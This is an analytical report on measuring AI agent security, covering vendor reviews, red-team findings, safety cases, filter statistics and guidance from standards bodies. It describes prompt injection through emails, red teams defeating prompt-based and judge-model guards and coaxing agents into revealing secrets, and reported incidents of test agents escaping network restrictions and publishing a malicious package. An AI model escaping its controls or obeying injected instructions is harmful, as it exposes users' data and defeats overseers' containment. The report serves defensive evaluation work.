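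The most quoted finding is that 83% of claimed defences lack independent verification. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, Neelou says that verification here means evidence from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents. The figure is therefore the share of defence points without public evidence, and doesn't mean that 83% of defences fail. A bank that has seen a vendor's confidential test results may have good reason to trust a control in this group. The evidence for the other 17% is not all strong. It includes documented compliance with standards, but the same review found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's defences once monitoring was excluded.

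The three scores combine into one:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score equals B, the blast radius. An agent with a D of 7 and a blast radius of 8 therefore scores 8, which the published scale labels "minimal risk". Another agent with the same D and attack surface but a blast radius of 2 scores 2, labelled "critical risk", although this agent could do far less damage. Adversa AI intends the score to reward capability that has matching defences, but a buyer who reads it as a measure of security could choose the more dangerous agent.

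Some of the review's statistical findings also follow partly from its scoring rules. Neelou and colleagues report that an agent's ability to execute tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. But they calculate blast radius partly from the agent's ability to run code, change files and use credentials, so a strong relationship was almost certain.

The review is more useful as a list of questions for vendors. For example, 37% of the agents scored well on logging and poorly on the protections that prevent harm. A vendor with such a product can truthfully claim extensive monitoring, but the logs mostly help explain an attack after it has succeeded.

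### What NVIDIA's testers found

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of its red team's attacks on agents. This is a vendor's account, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is NVIDIA's own. When an agent was exploitable, the testers typically found some or all of the same four failures: too many people could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, nothing restricted its outgoing network connections, and it could read passwords and keys in plain text.

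The most common protection the testers met was a prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous actions, sometimes with a second model as judge. They report defeating both routinely, but agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Strict limits on outgoing connections also forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. These limits still did not protect secrets, because the testers could often persuade the agent to reveal the secrets in the chat.

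The account supports enforcement outside the model, but it doesn't show how often agents fail. The testers chose which agents to examine, and the four failures come from agents they managed to exploit.

### When the set-up is not what its owner believes

Configuration belongs in the trusted base because even specialists can misconfigure their own systems. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test's network restrictions and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It also reports that an Anthropic agent under test published a malicious package that ran on 15 real computers.

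Companies may not know which agents they have. Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, though some of these may run only once a quarter. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) adds that idle agents kept their credentials, and that outsiders could start about a quarter of them through an unsecured web address. A company that tests only the agents its staff use every day would miss the idle ones.

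### What an operator can measure

An operator can see far more than the public can, including the tool calls that its software blocks. Suppose an address-book rule blocks 400 calls in a month, and a reviewer who compares each call with the user's request finds that 360 were legitimate, so 90% of the blocks were mistakes. If the assistant attempted 72,000 legitimate calls that month, the rule stopped only 0.5% of them. The operator needs both figures, because the first affects whether staff keep taking the alerts seriously and the second measures how much work users lose.

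The operator also needs to count finished tasks. In one benchmark test that Zorz describes, the PromptGuard filter blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE's training did, but the agent with the filter finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. The reviewer can't learn about attacks that got through by looking at blocked calls, so they should also check a random sample of allowed calls.

Time to detection is the time between a harmful call and somebody noticing it. The median for known incidents understates it because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The operator should also compare time to detection with the time available to prevent or undo the harm. Neelou and colleagues note that a payment can become irreversible within milliseconds, while a code change can often be reversed minutes or hours later. Detection within ten minutes may be fast enough for a coding agent but too slow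 for one that issues refunds. They estimate that 38% of the agents they reviewed complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react.

An operator can plant test attacks to get totals that are missing from data on real incidents. It sends the attacks through the agent's real channels with a harmless goal, such as making the agent send a message to a mailbox that the operator controls. The operator then knows how many attacks there were, when each began, how many succeeded and how many of the successes somebody noticed. Google has specialists simulate attacks in this way to look for new weaknesses in the Gemini features in its office software.

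These tests also show how many attacks could have succeeded unnoticed in a year without a known incident, by the same arithmetic as for a run of failed attacks. If staff notice 75% of the planted successes, and notice each real one independently at the same rate, they would miss three real ones in a row only 1.6% of the time. A year without a known incident is then good evidence that at most two attacks succeeded. If staff notice only 10%, such a year is compatible with as many as 28 successful attacks.

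To measure this share, the operator has to let some planted attacks succeed, for example by turning off the blocks on a test account. The monitoring staff shouldn't know when to expect these attacks. The result will be too optimistic if real attackers use techniques that are harder to detect than the planted ones.

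## Assembling the evidence into a security claim

A proof about an address-book check, a red team's results and an operator's logs all help to show whether an email assistant is secure, but they can't be averaged into one score. Engineers in safety-critical industries combine such evidence in an assurance case. They divide the top claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and they record the remaining doubts. When the top claim is about safety, they call the assurance case a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A case for an assistant in a travel agency therefore doesn't cover the same assistant in a hospital.

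*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates made up of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The arguments are easy to leave out. For example, a developer might present the evidence that none of 600 attacks succeeded and claim that at most 0.5% of future attacks will succeed. To connect the two, the developer also has to argue that the 600 attacks were independent and that future attacks will resemble them.

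### A published example

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a full case for a hypothetical developer. The attackers are the assistant's own users, who try to get past its safeguards and obtain help with some large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of this harm above a stated threshold. It depends on three smaller claims:

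- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route.
- While the safeguards and the developer's procedures are in force, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in force.

Each of these claims divides into subclaims. For example, the second requires red-teamers who are more competent than the novices they stand in for. The developer supports this by hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them large sums for success and making sure they own no shares in the company.

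The red team's results show how many hours it takes to obtain answers to a given number of harmful requests. A separate model estimates how many novices would spend that many hours, and how much harm would follow. The developer can compare the estimated harm with the threshold, which would be hard to do with an attack success rate alone.

Several of the case's lowest claims are supported only by expert judgement. The risk model also needs six assumptions, including that each attempt to cause harm is independent of the others. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make all six conservative.

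The developer also promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In a simulation with example figures, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the release of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, so a month is fast enough. This works because a novice needs weeks of help. But an injected email can make an assistant send out a calendar in seconds. Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open problem. A claim about injection must therefore rely much more on preventing the first success.

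*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for frontier AI in general because they tend to justify a finished system. In established industries, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies less to Clymer and colleagues' safety case, in which the developer keeps testing after release.

### Which evidence supports which part

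Suppose a company wants two properties from its email assistant. The assistant must send messages only to addresses the user has approved, and its messages must reveal nothing from the calendar except free and busy times.

A proof about a recipient-checking monitor can cover the first property but not the second. Whether a message reveals too much depends on the model, so the company needs adaptive tests for that property.

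The testers should count only attacks that the monitor can't block. If half of 600 attacks try to send mail to a stranger, the monitor will stop those 300 whatever the model does. Only the other 300 test the model, and if they all fail, the upper bound on their success rate is 1.0%, not the 0.5% that counting all 600 would give.

The company can use data from real use to check the assumptions behind both. It can compare the mail server's log with the monitor's log, and any message that appears only in the first has bypassed the monitor. Reports of real attacks can also show whether the testers left out a technique that attackers use.

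### Why failure rates don't multiply

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of injected emails. A vendor might multiply the two rates and claim that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

The vendor's figure is right only if the second filter catches the same share of the attack emails that the first filter missed as of those it caught. This is unlikely if both filters were trained on the same published attacks. In the invented test below, each filter misses 2% of attacks with familiar wording and 82% of the rest.

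| Attacks | Number | Missed by each filter | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 18 | 0.4 |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 82 | 67.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 67.6 |

About 6.8% of attacks get past both filters, nearly seven times the vendor's figure, even with the table's assumption that the filters' errors are independent within each group. An attacker who knows about the weakness will send only unfamiliar attacks, and 67% of those will get through.

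A tester can avoid the problem by attacking the whole system with both filters on, or by testing the second filter on the attacks that got past the first. The second method can require a very large test. If the first filter lets through 1% of attacks, the tester needs 10,000 attacks to get 100 for the second.

Some layers are awkward to test together. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper bans users who keep making suspicious requests, but banning red-teamers would leave them less time to look for other weaknesses. The developer therefore lets them keep their accounts, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds the time a second team needed to get around a ban to the time they spent. This method adds up time instead of multiplying failure rates, but it still assumes that work on one obstacle doesn't help with the other.

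Doubts about a proof should also be treated separately from a filter's miss rate. If a filter misses 1% of attacks, about ten of 1,000 will get past it. If there is a 1% chance that one of the proof's assumptions is false, the expected number of successful attacks may also be ten, but most probably none will succeed, and in the unlikely case that the assumption is false, all 1,000 might. Multiplying that 1% by a filter's miss rate would hide the possibility of a total failure.

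### A complete claim for the email assistant

The table sets out a claim for one version of the assistant, with the two properties labelled A and B. Every figure in it is invented.

| Part of the claim | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| Property A | The assistant sends messages only to addresses the user has approved |
| Property B | Its messages reveal nothing from the calendar except free and busy times |
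| Threat model | The attacker can send emails and invitations, may be an approved contact, knows the design and sees replies sent to him. He can't log in as the user or alter the software. He has unlimited attempts against A and 200 against B |
| Proof | A holds for every possible output of the model |
| Assumptions of the proof | Every outgoing email, invitation and sharing notice passes through the monitor. Only the user can change the approved list. The company runs the same monitor code that it verified |
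| Adaptive test of B | 0 successes in 600 independent scenarios, with a fresh automated attacker and 200 attempts in each |
| Upper bound for B | 0.5% of such campaigns, at 95% confidence |
| Check on the attacker | With the model-level defences off, it succeeded in 390 of the 600 scenarios |
| Human test of B | 12 experts worked separately for 40 hours each, with no success |
| Benign utility | 81% of 1,000 tasks without the defences, 74% with them |
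| Checks in use | Monthly comparison of the mail server's and monitor's logs. Staff noticed 40 of 50 planted attacks that succeeded |
| Outside the claim | False statements in summaries, and anything the timing of replies reveals |
| Events that void the claim | A new model, a new tool or a changed policy |

The automated attackers made up to 120,000 attempts in total, but each campaign counts as one trial. Treating all the attempts as independent would give a bound of 0.0025%, which is 200 times too low. The human test took 480 hours but counts as only 12 trials, so by itself it can't rule out that 22% of similar experts would succeed.

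If the testers overlook one leak in ten, the 0.5% bound for the automated test rises to about 0.55%.

A buyer can use the figures to decide whether the assistant is worth having. If a company expects 40 determined campaigns a year against property B, the bound implies an average of at most 0.2 successes a year, provided that the real attackers are no better than those in the test. The defences also prevent the assistant from completing 70 of every 1,000 tasks it would otherwise have finished.

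The events in the last row have different effects. A new model voids the test of B but leaves the proof of A intact. A new tool may void both, for example if it can share documents without going through the monitor. A policy that lets the assistant save new contacts voids the proof of A, even if the model and tools stay the same. The company has to measure benign utility again after any of these changes.

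One leaked appointment doesn't refute the bound for B, but it may reveal a technique that the automated attacker never tried. If it does, the company should add that technique to the attacker and repeat the test.

### A claim that nobody can test

Sysdig, a security company, recommends defending agents with three layers: limits on what the agent can do, detection while it runs, and governance. Sysdig's *The Comprehensive Guide to Prompt Injection Attacks in 2026* (2026) describes their combined effect in one sentence: "Together they cut risk in ways no single approach can." The guide is frank about the limits of current defences, and it says that none of the three layers is sufficient alone. But that sentence would remain true if the layers cut the attack success rate from 50% to 49%. To turn it into a claim that a buyer could check, Sysdig would have to add:

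- the action or disclosure that the layers prevent
- what the attacker controls and knows, and how many attempts he has
- the success rate with each layer alone and with all three, against the same attackers
- the number of independent trials behind those rates
- the assumptions behind any part that holds for every attack
- the share of ordinary tasks that the agent no longer completes
- the product version, and the changes that would require a new test

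### What outside bodies recommend

The Frontier Model Forum recommends a division of work similar to the one in the example. Fixed controls outside the agent's reasoning restrict what the agent can do, and classifiers may reduce the attacks that remain. In its June 2026 brief, the Forum advises against relying on detection alone, but gives no acceptable success rate, number of attempts or test size. It also says that many agent security issues still lack standard benchmarks or adversarial testing methods.

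In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and other security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to build test scenarios from a threat model, sample several outputs for the same prompt, vary the agent's tools and autonomy, and keep testing throughout development. They also recommend red teaming and several overlapping layers of control. The guidance doesn't set a pass mark, so one company could accept an attack success rate of 0.5% and another 20%, and both could still be following it.

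The agencies doubt that current tests could support a precise pass mark. They warn that test results may change with small differences in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". For now, they recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive, which would exclude many email assistants.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out how to assess agents. In January 2026 its centre CAISI, which ran the experiments on repeated attacks, asked the public for suggestions, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. NIST has since launched a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Keeping the data from developers should make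 it harder for them to train a model to pass the tests. A draft by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, gives later standards a common vocabulary for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, which would make threat models easier to compare.

NIST also favours controls outside the model, and has written that "model-only" guardrails are not yet fully equipped for the security problems of agents. Its ten principles for agent identity, published in October, separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that today's technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

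Another October document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the term US federal agencies must now use for AI), is less relevant to injection than it may seem, because it is mainly about agents that take significant "uninstructed" actions. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so an assistant that obeys a hostile email has not caused a control incident in this sense. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices leave the organisation's leaders to decide when to start or resume a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and those leaders must be satisfied with the risk.

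Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) set pass marks in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They propose 55 measures, each the percentage of test cases that the agent passes, and combine them in a weighted average to give a score out of 100. The draft classes agents that score at least 80 as "low risk" and suitable for deployment at scale, and requires those below 60 to go offline immediately. It is a work in progress by employees of China Mobile, not an adopted standard, and it expires in January 2027.

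An agent that passes 80% of cases on every measure scores 80, even though one injection in five succeeds. Han and colleagues add that a low-risk agent should have no medium- or high-risk defects, but their grading rules don't define a defect by any success rate.

Averaging can also hide a complete failure. In one of the draft's two case studies, an agent called Hermes scored zero for resisting indirect injection, jailbreaks and interference with its tool calls. It still got 57.3 overall, less than three points below the medium-risk band, because it did well on measures such as data deletion and sandbox isolation. Testers may also adjust the weights. The case study weighted Hermes's four category scores of 28.57, 7.41, 96.67 and 91.67 at 23%, 25%, 25% and 27%. Weights of 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% would raise its overall score to 63.7, which is in the medium-risk band.

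The scoring formula also ignores the size of the test. An agent that resists all of ten independent injections gets the same 100 points as one that resists all of 600, although the upper bound on the attack success rate is 26% for the first agent and 0.5% for the second. Han and colleagues recommend stating the exact system tested, the test environment and the limits of the evaluation when publishing any score, because readers may otherwise apply the score to every version of a product.
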